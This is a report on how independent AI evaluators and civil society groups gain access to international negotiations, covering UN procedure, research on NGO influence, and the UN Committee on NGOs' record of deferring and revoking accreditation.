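# Access Rights for Independent Evaluators and Civil Society in International AI Governance

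## What access to an international body consists of

An access rule determines who, other than states, may attend an international body's meetings, speak at them, see its documents or advise it. In bodies such as the United Nations (UN) and the World Trade Organization, usually only member governments make decisions. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs), companies, universities and trade unions take part on the terms those governments allow. These terms matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have started to negotiate over it, while much of the relevant knowledge is held by the companies that build AI systems and the outside organisations that test them.

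Tallberg (2013), in *The Opening Up of International Organizations*, found that virtually every international organisation now involves NGOs, businesses or scientists "at some level". But access varies widely between bodies. Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*, examined 298 councils, committees, secretariats and other bodies inside 50 organisations. In 2010, 86 of these bodies were still entirely closed to outsiders, including the Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund. Within the UN, the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) has admitted NGOs since its founding, while the General Assembly has always been less open. Outsiders' access to the UN therefore depends on the body, and often on the meeting.

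### How a negotiation runs

Gleckman warns in *Procedure and Format* that no two treaty negotiations follow the same rules and that some of the rules are unwritten. The UN climate talks are the easiest to describe because the climate convention's secretariat has published the *Presiding Officers' Guide to the UNFCCC Process* (UNFCCC, 2025), a handbook for the people who chair the meetings.

States need a mandate before any meeting. For the plastics treaty, the UN Environment Assembly adopted a resolution in 2022 that opened the talks and set their parameters (International Union for Conservation of Nature [IUCN], 2023).

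A session then opens in plenary, the full meeting of all states. The plenary adopts an agenda and assigns each item to a smaller forum, which the climate talks call a contact group or an informal consultation. All states may normally attend these too. The delegates who chair the forum listen to opening positions and then, with the secretariat's help, write a first draft with square brackets around disputed wording. Delegations respond and the chairs revise the draft, repeatedly if needed. When delegations cannot agree on a paragraph, a drafting group works on it. This is a still smaller meeting, generally by invitation, known in the climate talks as an "informal informal". The drafting group cannot make decisions and reports its wording back to the larger forum, which sends the finished text to a closing plenary for adoption.

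States in the climate talks adopt a text by consensus, which means that none formally objects when the chair proposes it, though some may still dislike parts of it. They failed to agree on a voting rule at their first conference in 1995 and have worked under draft rules without one since, so they vote only in a few special cases, such as elections and treaty amendments. In other UN settings, a delegation may ask the committee to vote on a draft when efforts at consensus have failed, according to the UN training text *The Process of Negotiation*.

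Outside experts have fewer opportunities to give technical advice as negotiations proceed. According to the United Nations text, a conference can only agree on something that somebody has formally proposed, so an outside expert with a better definition has to find a delegation to propose it or a chair to write it in. This is easiest before a draft exists. The climate secretariat circulates the agenda and supporting documents at least six weeks before a meeting, and the preparation can include technical papers and submissions requested from observers. Later, the phrases still in brackets tend to be politically difficult, and a technical correction may upset a compromise that took days to reach. A state can still propose an amendment in the closing plenary, but any other state can block it.

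Stockholm Resilience Centre (2016), drawing on a survey of NGOs, advises them to get involved early in the UN Environment Programme's work, when they have most influence. States have accepted the principle of early involvement in at least one field. The parties to a European convention on environmental rights adopted the guidelines in UNECE's *Promoting the Application of the Principles of the Aarhus Convention* (2005), which call for public participation "at a stage when options are still open". The guidelines are recommendations and cover only environmental matters.

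This pattern has two exceptions. First, late in a session the chair may call in the heads of delegation, and each may be allowed one subject expert, so an expert already inside a delegation can matter in the last days. Second, if states end a session without agreeing which draft to carry forward, the next session starts over.

### The levels of access

Outsiders can follow this process from several distances. The table sets them out in order, with the climate talks' practice as UNFCCC describes it.

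| Level | What it allows | Practice in the climate talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following a webcast | Hearing public statements and formal adoption | Plenaries of the governing bodies are normally public and webcast |
| Sitting in the room | Learning which state wants what | Contact groups are open unless a third of the states present object or the chair closes the meeting; in informal consultations one objecting state is enough |
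| Speaking | Putting a point to all delegations at once | After the states, if time remains and they agree |
| Seeing drafts | Checking the actual wording | Chairs circulate revised drafts by email and should publish them online before the next meeting |
| Commenting on drafts | Suggesting other wording | Written submissions on request; chairs may also encourage written statements |
| Joining the drafting group | Arguing over the words while states settle them | Closed to observers unless states decide otherwise |

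The order is rough. Someone at home can read a climate draft online that an observer in the building never gets to speak about.

Tallberg and colleagues use a coarser scale for their 298 bodies, from 0 to 4. Level 0 is no access, 1 is watching a meeting or getting a briefing, 2 is special meetings for outsiders, 3 is making statements or working on joint projects, and 4 is voting or lodging legal complaints. The scale works for comparing hundreds of bodies over sixty years, but it has no separate level for seeing drafts. That may be the access that matters most for technical experts, because they can't correct a definition they haven't read.

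The word "observer" is not much help either, because different bodies attach quite different rights to it. In a chart of its specialised bodies, UNFCCC uses it for someone who only follows the meetings and occasionally gets a chance to speak. A "participant" there exchanges views with states, and a "member" is formally nominated to contribute alongside them.

Practice can also fall short of the rules. The climate talks' daily programme marks each negotiation as open or closed, according to UNFCCC, so a badge alone does not admit its holder to every negotiation. At the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, Devex reported concerns that only four observers from environmental groups had got into the negotiations during the first two days. IPEN (2025), a campaign network on toxic pollution and a party to the dispute, complains that the fifth round of plastics talks included many closed meetings and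 that nobody justified excluding observers. On the second point, the 2005 guidelines call for exclusions to follow clear standards that outsiders can read, in advance if possible.

There are serious reasons to keep observers out of some meetings, though. The UNFCCC gives candour as its reason for excluding them from the smallest ones. The United Nations text also cites time, arguing that many conferences would never reach an outcome if every delegation, let alone every observer, took part in the final negotiations. But this exclusion harms states too. In IISD's *What Makes a Successful Environmental Negotiation Possible?*, Lynn Wagner, who has attended UN environmental talks for 29 years, recalls the closing plenary of the Copenhagen climate conference, where many governments protested that the group drafting the text had excluded them. Wagner thinks governments need to feel fairly treated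 during the talks if they are to carry out the result at home, so limiting talks to a small group can make an agreement less valuable even though it makes one easier to reach.

### The routes in

An outsider can arrive by six routes. They differ mainly in who makes the decision.

Standing accreditation admits an organisation to a body's meetings until further notice. The best-known form is consultative status with ECOSOC, which lets an organisation submit written statements and speak. A committee of 19 states screens the applicants. The climate convention has its own admission process, and the NGOs it admits work through self-organised constituencies, such as one for youth.

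Accreditation for one process covers a single negotiation or session. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN discussion forum that the General Assembly set up in August 2025, arranges registration for each session. Global Partners Digital's guide *UN AI Governance* advises civil society groups not to assume that admission to one session guarantees admission to the next.

An invitation is a still narrower form of access. It may bring a guest very close to the decision, but it gives no right to come back. For example, the Scientific Council of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization can invite guest experts, and NGOs occasionally brief the UN Security Council, according to *Negotiations and Decision Making at the United Nations*.

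NGO staff also sometimes sit on government delegations as advisers. A single government chooses them, and they can attend meetings that observers cannot, potentially including those of the drafting group, but they are there to help that government.

People are appointed to expert panels for their knowledge, and their role is to advise. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who present an annual assessment to the Global Dialogue. They inform the discussion but do not negotiate its text. States have hardly any text to negotiate there either, because the co-chairs write the Dialogue's summary without negotiating it with them.

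The last route is a contract with the secretariat, the body's permanent staff. In the climate talks, the secretariat writes technical papers and helps chairs to draft, so a specialist working for it could affect the text at an early stage without any state voting on the appointment. Secretariats sometimes admit outsiders before governments do. Tallberg and colleagues found that the management of the Asian Development Bank began doing so in the mid-1980s, and that the bank's Board of Governors followed later and to a lesser extent. This kind of involvement is hard to see from outside, because climate drafts never go out under the name of the secretariat or a consultant.

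### Evaluators and other civil society groups

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of AI systems to establish their capabilities, safety properties and risks. Evaluators may red-team a system, which means attacking it to see what harmful behaviour they can provoke, or score it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. A third-party evaluator does such work, or checks a developer's safety claims, from outside the company that built the system.

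Evaluators include nonprofits, university groups, companies and government institutes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial evaluators range from established firms to individual consultants. The consultancy Accenture recently partnered with the AI developer Anthropic to build an evaluation practice. In 2025 the government institutes of Singapore and the United Kingdom led a joint test of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Kenya's institute built test tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili, though Adan and colleagues found no record of it running the models itself.

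The government institutes are independent of the developer but not of their own state, and their staff can reach negotiators through their government. A nonprofit or university laboratory does not have this access unless a government offers it a seat on its delegation.

Evaluators can report what a system does under test, while rights groups, unions and consumer organisations mostly bring evidence of how it affects people. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the same model may screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another. A test of the model alone will not reveal which applicants lost out. They also point to research finding that current evaluations concentrate on the capabilities of text models and underassess effects on people and society. Groups closer to the people affected have an advantage here. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and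 colleagues, 2015) describes human rights NGOs collecting information on violations, passing on the views of those affected, and noticing breaches of international rules that officials at headquarters would miss. A negotiator needs evaluators when working on a clause about testing before release, but rights groups probably know more about remedies for people whom a system has harmed. Some organisations can supply both kinds of evidence.

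### Institutional access and model access

Everything above concerns institutional access, meaning access to an international body and its negotiators. To test an AI system, evaluators also need model access, which covers the system itself and non-public information about it. States and secretariats control institutional access, while companies control most model access. Most evaluators get no more model access than ordinary users do, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and they depend on the companies' goodwill for anything better.

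An organization can easily have access to an international body without access to the AI systems under discussion, or the reverse. An NGO with consultative status may have a speaking slot at the UN but no means of testing the system it is speaking about. An evaluator may know a system well but have no way to reach a delegate, or may have accepted limits on what it can report.

Recent changes have mostly concerned model access. In September 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, committed to embedding independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges before a model's release. Kalkar and colleagues are sceptical because tensions over publishing the findings have already appeared and the companies still set the terms. Laws can partly limit the companies' control. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.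 California's new law lets organisations earn an official designation as verifiers but does not require developers to use them. Neither kind of law would give evaluators a place in treaty negotiations, and UN accreditation does not include a right to inspect a company's model.

### Three outcomes, one of them easy to count

Researchers can search the record of access rules to find out who was admitted, what information reached the negotiators, and what changed in the text.

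Admission to an international body creates a record. The UN climate convention, for example, publishes lists of the organisations it has admitted, so anyone can count them. But this count only shows how many organisations are allowed to take part. Tallberg and colleagues distinguish access, the right to take part, from participation, which means actually attending. An NGO with no travel budget may have access but be unable to participate.

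Information is harder to trace. A written submission may be archived, but the archive will not show whether a delegate read it. At the climate talks, many of the useful exchanges are about drafts with no formal status and take place in small meetings that typically do not appear on the official programme.

Changes in the text are the hardest to assess, because they call for a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, say influence has occurred when NGOs intentionally transmit information that alters negotiators' behaviour. A group of evaluators might ask for a clause on independent testing and see one in the final treaty, but several governments may have wanted it anyway. If the group gets a much weaker clause than it asked for, there might have been none without its efforts. And if a delegation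 took up the group's wording, the record may show only the delegation's name. Andresen and Gulbrandsen complain that studies have often confused influence with access, activity or resources.

Tallberg and colleagues acknowledge in their 2015 article that they cannot measure influence directly, so they asked NGOs to rate their own impact on policy from 1 to 10 and collected 423 questionnaires. Among NGOs working with the UN's central bodies, 45 percent gave themselves a 6 or more. To test for exaggeration, the researchers checked whether groups that live on membership fees, and so have supporters to impress, rated themselves higher than others. These groups did not rate themselves significantly higher, and business groups with a motive to look harmless did not rate themselves lower. Interviews with nineteen UN and government officials revealed no such differences either. These checks are sensible,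 but they would miss exaggeration that all the groups share. The ratings are therefore good enough for comparing one NGO with another, which is how the researchers used them, but the 45 percent figure does not show how often NGOs change UN policy.

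## Theory and cross-organisation data on the influence of outside experts

Governments that admit outsiders to a negotiation may gain information they lack, but they may also have more documents to read, more demands to satisfy and less privacy. Political scientists have developed a theory around each possibility and tested both on data from dozens of international organisations. Most of the data cover NGOs and business groups in general, so technical specialists are hard to identify separately.

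### Trading access for information

The exchange theory comes from research on lobbying in American and European politics. Policymakers often do not know what effects a decision will have or how the people affected will react. Interest groups often do know, because they specialise in the issues that affect them, but they need access to policymakers to influence the decision. Both sides therefore have a reason to exchange information for access. Tallberg and colleagues applied this argument to international organisations in their 2015 article on NGO influence. They expect these organisations to need outside information at least as much as governments do, because a secretariat rarely has the staff or expertise of a national administration.

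The drawback of this trade is that an NGO will present its information in a way that suits its cause. Officials know this and try to screen what they receive, but thorough checking takes a lot of work, so they accept some bias in return for free research. The decision then differs from the one they would have made alone, and that difference is the NGO's influence. On this theory, an environmental group behaves much like an industry lobby, whatever its principles.

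Writing about environmental institutions in 1997, Raustiala argued that active NGO participation helps states to regulate globally without undermining their sovereignty. Vikberg's conference paper, *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations*, suggests that NGOs can help delegates judge the consequences of a policy, and that an NGO that knows what different governments want may spot a compromise they have missed. Having more NGOs involved can also help, because in Raustiala's words "the plurality of sources provides a check on exaggeration". For instance, a delegate who hears the same test result from an AI company and from one of its critics has better reason to believe it. Vikberg places Jens Steffek's 2013 work in the same tradition, which holds that organisations engage with outsiders to get resources they need.

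If this is right, states should open bodies that do technically complex work, run programmes on the ground, or have to catch governments breaking the rules. Tallberg and colleagues derive these conditions in their 2014 article on access. States should be less welcoming once hard bargaining begins. Raustiala noted that governments may not want NGOs around when they "desire secrecy to air possible compromises" or have started trading concessions.

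### Overload and competing demands

Vikberg also collects the opposing arguments. Hans Agné pointed out in 2016 that participation requires meeting planning, accreditation procedures and travel services. Somebody also has to read and assess what the outsiders submit, a burden that Adam Chalmers studied in EU lawmaking. Anne Rasmussen and Dimiter Toshkov put more weight on conflict. Outsiders bring preferences as well as facts, and each new preference may add an issue to already difficult talks. Their presence also reduces candour, since a delegate is less likely to float a concession in front of people who may publicise it.

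States that worry about overload should admit few outsiders, select them carefully, and negotiate without them when time is short or the parties disagree widely. Cecilia Albin thinks NGOs can make negotiations more effective, but she still wanted admission criteria strict enough to keep them from overwhelming the process.

Both theories therefore predict that states will exclude outsiders from the final bargaining, so evidence that they do so does not help to choose between the theories. The exchange theory predicts that states will agree on more as more outsiders gain access, while the overload theory predicts that they will agree on less.

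Neither theory pays much attention to power. McWard (2023), in *Allies of Convenience*, argues that the United States widens NGO access when it starts to lose control of an organisation. The evidence includes declassified reports and a dataset on NGO participation in the World Bank from 1982 to 2011, built from more than 1,000 archival documents. In this account, NGOs act independently once inside, but their presence dilutes the influence of others and gives powerful states more chances to intervene. A government that suspected this might oppose NGO access no matter how useful the information was or how few groups applied.

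### Which doors are closed

The 2014 article uses the best data on access rules. Its dataset, which Stockholm University calls TRANSACCESS, covers 1950 to 2010 and is also the basis for Tallberg's book. The researchers sorted a list of 182 organisations by issue area and world region, then drew 50 at random. The sample therefore includes the International Coffee Organization as well as the UN. The dataset covers only formal rules.

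Tallberg and colleagues found that human rights bodies were by far the most open in 2010. Finance and security bodies were the most closed, as they had been throughout the sixty years. Openness also varied by stage of policymaking. Bodies that monitor and enforce compliance were the most open, and bodies that make decisions were consistently the least open. Openness can also vary widely within one organisation. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe set up both a human rights office and a Forum for Security Cooperation in the early 1990s. The office was very open from the start, while the forum had only recently begun to offer limited access at the time of the study.

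Access for outside organisations grew quickly after 1990, and nearly three quarters of the long-run increase came from existing bodies that changed their rules. But decision-making bodies that open up tend to grant only limited access. For example, the Ministerial Conference of the World Trade Organization (WTO) attracts several hundred outside organisations, but its rules allow them only to observe plenary sessions.

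Tallberg and colleagues then tested which features of an organisation were associated with openness. Security work had the largest negative effect, and a democratic membership had the largest positive effect. Protests against an organisation made no significant difference after 1990. In the main analysis, the number of NGOs available to take part in an organisation's work made no significant difference either.

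The results for the exchange theory were mixed. Bodies whose members had strong incentives to cheat were more open, as the theory predicts, and bodies with programmes on the ground were also more open after 1990. Technical complexity had no significant effect in either period. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that organisations meet their need for technical expertise internally. The International Whaling Commission, for example, has a Scientific Committee made up of member states' own experts.

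The measure of complexity was crude. The researchers gave each body one of three scores based on official descriptions of its tasks, which cannot show whether delegates faced a question they were unable to answer. Even so, the results give evaluators little reason to expect that states will open a meeting because its subject is difficult. There is better precedent for admitting evaluators who can check whether others are keeping an agreement. The security result suggests that evaluators will get less access if states come to treat AI as a security matter.

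### A survey of outsiders

Access rules do not show whether outside groups had any influence, so Tallberg and colleagues used self-ratings of influence that they collected from 423 NGOs, a category in which they included business associations, trade unions and research institutes. They had approached 900 between December 2011 and July 2012. Interviewers telephoned groups involved in the UN's central bodies, and 74 percent completed the questionnaire. Groups involved in the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States received a web version, which 34 percent completed.

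Respondents answered for the body they knew best. Besides the 1-to-10 impact rating, they reported how often their group supplied policy expertise and information on stakeholders' views and needs, and how many opportunities it had to be involved. They also answered questions about money, alliances and public campaigning, which are rival explanations of influence. Tallberg and colleagues then estimated how the impact rating changed with each factor, holding the others constant.

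| Factor | UN central bodies | UNEP | Three regional organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplying information very commonly rather than never | 2.3 points higher | No consistent direct effect | No effect |
| Many opportunities for access rather than none | 1.6 points higher | 3.3 points higher | 3.6 points higher |
| More staff | No effect | No consistent effect | No effect |
| Campaigning to the public | No effect | No consistent effect | Lower, but only in the simplest analysis |
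| Working with non-profit groups | No effect | No consistent effect | Higher |
| Working with for-profit groups | Higher in most analyses | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

The exchange theory had the most support in the UN. Groups that supplied more information reported more access, and groups with more access reported more influence. Information also had an effect on influence separate from access. In UNEP, information seemed to increase influence only by increasing access, and in the regional organisations it did not seem to have any effect. Groups active in the early stages of UN policymaking also rated their influence higher, which is consistent with the advice to NGOs to get involved early.

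Money made little difference, but this may be because poor groups rarely reach the UN. About half of the groups that declined the telephone interview cited a lack of resources.

The nineteen interviews with UN and government officials were mostly consistent with the survey. When asked what increases an NGO's impact, 87 percent emphasised expertise, information on stakeholders' views and informal contacts. A French representative said that a message has to "fit into the diplomatic process" and that being loud without adding anything is useless. One UN official said that "without a mechanism for consulting, NGOs become useless."

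The most serious reason to discount the survey's numbers is that a single respondent rated each group's access, use of information and influence. An optimist will rate all three highly, so the ratings will correlate even if information has no effect on influence. Tallberg and colleagues compared membership groups with other groups to detect exaggeration, but that comparison would not reveal this problem. They do cite studies of the Danish Parliament and the US Congress in which lobbyists' own ratings matched other measures of influence. Those studies are somewhat reassuring, although outsiders can follow a parliament much more easily than a closed drafting group.

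The direction of causation is also uncertain. Officials may invite a group because it is already influential. The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show whether the invitation or the influence came first.

Based on the theory, Tallberg and colleagues also expected information to matter most when a group had access. But access did not significantly strengthen the link between information and influence in any of their samples. The samples were small (57 usable responses for all three regional organisations together), so the tests could have missed a real effect.

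Their explanation for the weak regional results is also only partly convincing. They note that NGOs there work more on human rights and security, where states guard their control, and less on science and the environment. But human rights bodies are the most open in the TRANSACCESS data, and 88 percent of the regional groups reported some or many opportunities for access. If the explanation is right, states can give outsiders generous access on a subject and still pay little attention to their views.

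### The groups that never got in

Of the 423 groups, 377 had accreditation. The 46 without it came from a yearbook in which organisations list the international bodies that interest them. Some had probably chosen to work informally and others had no choice, but the survey does not separate the two. A group that gave up after being turned down would be unlikely to appear in the sample.

This matters because states do not exclude groups at random. If a government blocked the NGOs with the most damaging evidence about it, the survey would mainly cover less threatening groups and could not show what the excluded ones would have achieved if admitted. It could also make exclusion look less harmful than it is, since the admitted groups may do reasonably well.

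The access result has some value because almost 30 percent of the UN respondents reported few opportunities or none. It supports the claim that, among groups already in contact with an organisation, those with more opportunities feel more influential. Applying it to groups that states have refused access requires an untested assumption.

### Counting decisions in fifteen bodies

Vikberg uses counts rather than self-ratings, recording for 15 bodies in eight global organisations how many outside organisations attended each year between 1975 and 2017 and how many policies the body adopted. The eight include the World Health Organization (WHO), the WTO and the International Whaling Commission.

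Simply comparing attendance with output could easily mislead, because a disease outbreak might bring more NGOs to the WHO and also lead to more resolutions, even if the NGOs caused none of them. Vikberg therefore studied two bodies in nearly every organisation, usually the full assembly and the smaller executive council. An outbreak should add to the work of both, so it becomes a less likely explanation if attendance and output rise in the World Health Assembly while neither changes in the Executive Board. The method cannot rule out causes that affect only one body, such as an assembly agenda item that attracts NGOs and also generates resolutions.

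Vikberg found no general relationship between the number of outsiders and the number of policies. Nor did it matter whether they were business groups or civil society organisations. Two conditions did make a difference:

- **What outsiders may do.** Where they could take an active part, for example by making statements, ten more organisations went with about 4 percent more policies. Where they could only watch, ten more went with about 2 percent fewer.
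- **How many attend.** Going from 10 organisations to 20 went with 5 percent more policies, and going from 90 to 100 with 4 percent more. The effect turned negative at around 365.

The second result is much more favourable to outsiders than the word "overload" suggests. Most of the bodies had 20 to 40 outside organisations present, and rarely more than 100. Only the WTO's Ministerial Conference passed the turning point, and in only four of the years studied. One was 2003, when the conference in Cancún ended in failure. Vikberg cites research by Mario Pianta on how activists there strengthened the position of developing countries in a dispute with richer ones. That account concerns competing interests and has little to do with delegates having too much to read.

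The result on active participation is less certain. When Vikberg left out the Ministerial Conference, the advantage of active over passive access reversed in the stricter comparison. Vikberg considers that estimate unreliable, because dropping the conference also removes the WTO's other body and leaves few cases in which outsiders only watch. That is reasonable, but it means the original finding depends heavily on the WTO. The stricter analysis also gives the passive estimate a standard error that rounds to zero, which is implausibly precise for eight organisations. The 4 and 2 percent figures are best taken as tentative evidence of the direction of the effect.

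The study also counts only how many policies are adopted, regardless of their importance or quality. Vikberg acknowledges that adopted policies may be watered down, unfit for their purpose or ignored. If outsiders help weaker states to reject a bad agreement, as some would say happened in Cancún, this appears in the data as lower output.

### Stronger agreements and slower ones

Other large studies seem to contradict one another, and Vikberg's paper is partly an attempt to explain why. In Vikberg's summary, Tobias Böhmelt and Carola Betzold found in 2013 that states tend to make stronger environmental commitments when many environmental NGOs take part. Ranjit Lall found in 2017 that organisations with institutionalised alliances with outside stakeholders tend to solve problems better. But Rasmussen and Toshkov found that consulting outsiders slowed down EU lawmaking, and Chalmers found that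 this happened particularly when many outsiders took part. Agné found signs that stakeholder participation makes organisations react more slowly to crises. Thomas Sommerer and colleagues gathered data on the decisions of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2015, and Vikberg lists their work among the studies with a negative or null result.

Vikberg's answer is that the effect depends on the conditions. A simpler explanation is that these researchers measured different things. Outsiders could both slow a negotiation and improve the resulting agreement, in which case both theories would be partly right. Whether to admit them would then depend on how harmful a delay is. It may be very harmful in a crisis, but a few more months of talks could be worthwhile for a treaty meant to last for decades if they produce better definitions.

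### Technical expertise in these data

None of this research isolates the effect of technical knowledge. The main survey measure adds how often a group supplies policy expertise to how often it reports stakeholders' views, so an engineer's measurements and a trade union's account of its members' wishes raise the same score. The measure also doesn't account for whether the information was correct or new to negotiators.

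Vikberg comes closest to separating out specialists, with a category for research institutes and other groups that do not clearly represent an interest. Attendance by these groups had no distinguishable effect on output in the main analysis. But the category mixes research institutes with other groups, and Vikberg still measured output by the number of policies, which would not change if a laboratory persuaded delegates to correct a definition.

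Vikberg counted only organisations that attended in their own right, so the data omit many specialists. They exclude invited speakers and experts, whose role Vikberg thought too different to combine with the rest, as well as members of government delegations and specialists who work for the secretariat under contract. An evaluator might well prefer one of these routes to observer status, but the data provide almost no evidence of how well they work. Finding out would require following particular negotiations and comparing what the experts told delegates with what changed between one draft and the next.

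## The accreditation record of the UN Committee on NGOs

The UN's Committee on NGOs, which screens applicants for consultative status with ECOSOC, works through hundreds of applications a year in broadcast meetings. These meetings provide a better record of the groups that states have kept out than surveys of admitted NGOs do. The committee rarely refuses applicants outright, and its members keep groups out mostly by asking them more questions.

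### The rules on paper

ECOSOC resolution 1996/31, *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), sets out the criteria. States intended consultation to let ECOSOC get expert advice from organisations with special competence, and to let organisations that represent important parts of public opinion express their views. Technical knowledge therefore counts in an applicant's favour, and the Committee has instructions to pay particular attention to groups whose expertise ECOSOC may want.

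An applicant must work on subjects within ECOSOC's remit. *A Practical Guide to the UN Committee on NGOs* (Openshaw and Evans, 2017) lists the main ones as sustainable development, social development, the status of women, population and human rights. The applicant's aims must conform to the UN Charter, and it must have existed for at least two years. It needs a headquarters, an executive officer and a democratically adopted constitution. Its members should control its policies by voting or through another democratic and transparent process, and most of its money should come from them or from national affiliates. A group funded mainly by other sources, such as grants, has to explain this "to the satisfaction of the Committee", and every group must declare any government support. If the applicant is a national organisation, its home government may also give its views, and the applicant may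 respond.

The tests on funding and membership leave the Committee a lot of discretion, since plenty of research organisations have grants and no voting members.

Successful applicants receive one of three classes of status:

| Class | Intended for | Main rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | Large international groups concerned with most of ECOSOC's work | Observing public meetings; written statements of up to 2,000 words; proposing agenda items; speaking to ECOSOC if the Committee recommends it and ECOSOC agrees |
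| Special | Groups with competence in a few of ECOSOC's fields | Observing public meetings; written statements of up to 500 words to ECOSOC and 1,500 to its commissions; consultation with commissions; speaking to ECOSOC only if no commission covers the subject |
| Roster | Groups that can make occasional useful contributions | Attending meetings in their own field; written statements and speaking on request |

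None of these classes gives an organisation a place in the drafting group. UN conferences admit organisations with status as a rule, but under the resolution their participation "does not entail a negotiating role". Writing a study may suit technical organisations better than a speaking slot. An ECOSOC commission can recommend that a specialised NGO write one for it, and the usual word limits then do not apply.

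### How a question defers an application

The NGO Branch, an office of the UN secretariat, screens applications and passes them to the Committee, which meets in New York twice a year. The chair calls out the applicants one by one and asks for questions or comments. In a typical exchange from May 2026, recorded on UN Transcripts, a site with automatic transcripts of UN meetings, Algeria asked a group called Amiva for its financial statements for 2024 and 2025, and the chair moved on. Nobody had a question for the next applicant, Action pour la paix et le développement, so the Committee recommended it immediately. ECOSOC must approve each recommendation, and it usually does.

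UN staff forward the question to a group in Amiva's position. If the group answers quickly, the Committee can sometimes return to the application in the same session, but the application generally waits until the next one, about six months later (Inboden, 2021, *China at the UN*). Any member may then ask another question. Resolution 1996/31 sets no limit on these questions, so a state can keep asking for years without accepting an answer (Symank, 2017, *A 'Global Crackdown on Civil Society'*). If the applicant stops answering, the Committee eventually closes the application.

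No one has to vote against the group at any point. Applicants have a right to answer objections before the Committee decides, but this right is of little use when a state raises no objection and only asks for more information. Symank adds that an open vote carries political risk, which makes deferral more attractive. According to the official report (United Nations, 2024), the Committee refused two applicants at its second session of 2024 and closed the applications of 45 others that had missed the deadline to respond.

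Some of the Committee's questions are reasonable, such as a request for accounts, which follows directly from the funding rule. Others are harder to connect to the criteria. Peace Brigades International, which works with human rights defenders, came before the Committee at seven meetings between 2016 and 2019, and China questioned it at every one. Chinese delegates asked, among other things, how it chose its volunteers and what it meant by "peaceful social change". It received consultative status in 2020.

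### The 2026 sessions

The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which published Openshaw and Evans's guide, sends observers to the Committee and campaigns for its reform. *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process* (2026) gives ISHR's counts for January, and *UN NGO Committee resumed session* (2026) gives its counts for the resumed session in May.

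| Applications recommended | January 2026 | Resumed session 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New | 148 of 237 (62%) | 71 of 102 (70%) |
| Deferred from earlier sessions | 66 of 381 (17%) | 19 of 361 (5%) |
| All | 214 of 618 (35%) | 90 of 463 (19%) |

At the resumed session, the Committee recommended 90 groups, deferred 322 and closed 49 applications, according to the transcript of its closing meeting (UN Transcripts, 2026). ISHR may be a campaigner, but its totals match the Committee's own.

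The "record low of 5%" in ISHR's headline covers only applications deferred from earlier sessions. The overall approval rate was about 19 percent, and new applications were approved at a slightly higher rate than in January. The overall rate fell partly because the Committee took up fewer than half as many new applications as in January, and new applications succeed far more often than deferred ones. The UN's financial crisis may have contributed to the smaller number of new applications. In January, the head of the NGO Branch had warned that the crisis was shrinking the office and might reduce the number of applications it could submit.

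The 5 percent is still a bad result for anyone in the queue. Some of the gap between new and deferred applicants is expected, since uncontroversial groups leave the queue quickly and the difficult or badly documented ones stay. But two of the 49 closed applications came from groups that had applied nearly a decade earlier and answered questions for more than eight years before they stopped.

China, India and Pakistan asked nearly half of the questions in January and more than half in the resumed session. The United States asked none in January, which ISHR calls a notable departure from its past practice. The frequent questioners were a little different from 2016 to 2019. In the Committee's records for those years, Inboden counted 340 questions from China, 337 from South Africa, 283 from India, 220 from Cuba and 172 from Russia. Such counts show who causes delay, but they count a request for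 a missing balance sheet the same as a seventh question about volunteers.

### Fifteen years in the queue

The best-known case is the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination. By 2016 the Committee had deferred its application 18 times, which Symank identifies as the longest deferral of any application. *The UN NGO Committee*, published in CIVICUS Lens by the civil society alliance CIVICUS, attributes the delay to persistent obstruction by India. The network received consultative status in 2022, 15 years after applying, when campaigners took the case to ECOSOC.

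ECOSOC, which has 54 members, can overturn the Committee's decisions, but a deferred application reaches it only if a friendly state first forces the Committee to decide. The United States did this for the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea, a Washington group whose application China, Russia, Iran and South Africa had delayed with questions. American diplomats called a vote in the Committee and lost, as they expected. ECOSOC could then review the decision, and it granted the group consultative status. This remedy is workable only for groups that have a determined government behind them.

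### Removing groups already admitted

The Committee can also recommend that ECOSOC suspend an NGO's status for up to three years or withdraw it. Resolution 1996/31 lists three grounds: a pattern of acts contrary to the UN Charter, including "politically motivated acts" against member states; money from international crime; and three years without a useful contribution to the UN's work. The NGO must get written reasons and a chance to respond.

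On 26 January 2026 Algeria complained about two groups. It alleged that Il Cenacolo, from Italy, was not on the Italian register of NGOs and had made politically motivated statements at the Human Rights Council. It accused CIRAC, a Geneva group concerned with the African human rights charter, of selling passes to UN premises and speaking on matters outside its expertise. Both groups apparently sent some information, which Algeria found insufficient. On 30 January Algeria called for a decision. Switzerland asked for a delay so that members could read a translation of CIRAC's reply, which had arrived in French that morning. A motion to adjourn failed, and the Committee voted 11 to 4, with one abstention, to recommend withdrawing Il Cenacolo's status and suspending CIRAC's for a year.

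ECOSOC took up the two decisions on 10 June. Switzerland read out a joint statement on behalf of 36 states, published by Sweden Abroad as *Joint Statement at the ECOSOC Management Segment* (2026). The states complained that the two groups had received no clear written reasons and that the Committee had only a few hours to consider the groups' answers. The president then put the decisions to the room, nobody objected, and ECOSOC adopted both without a vote.

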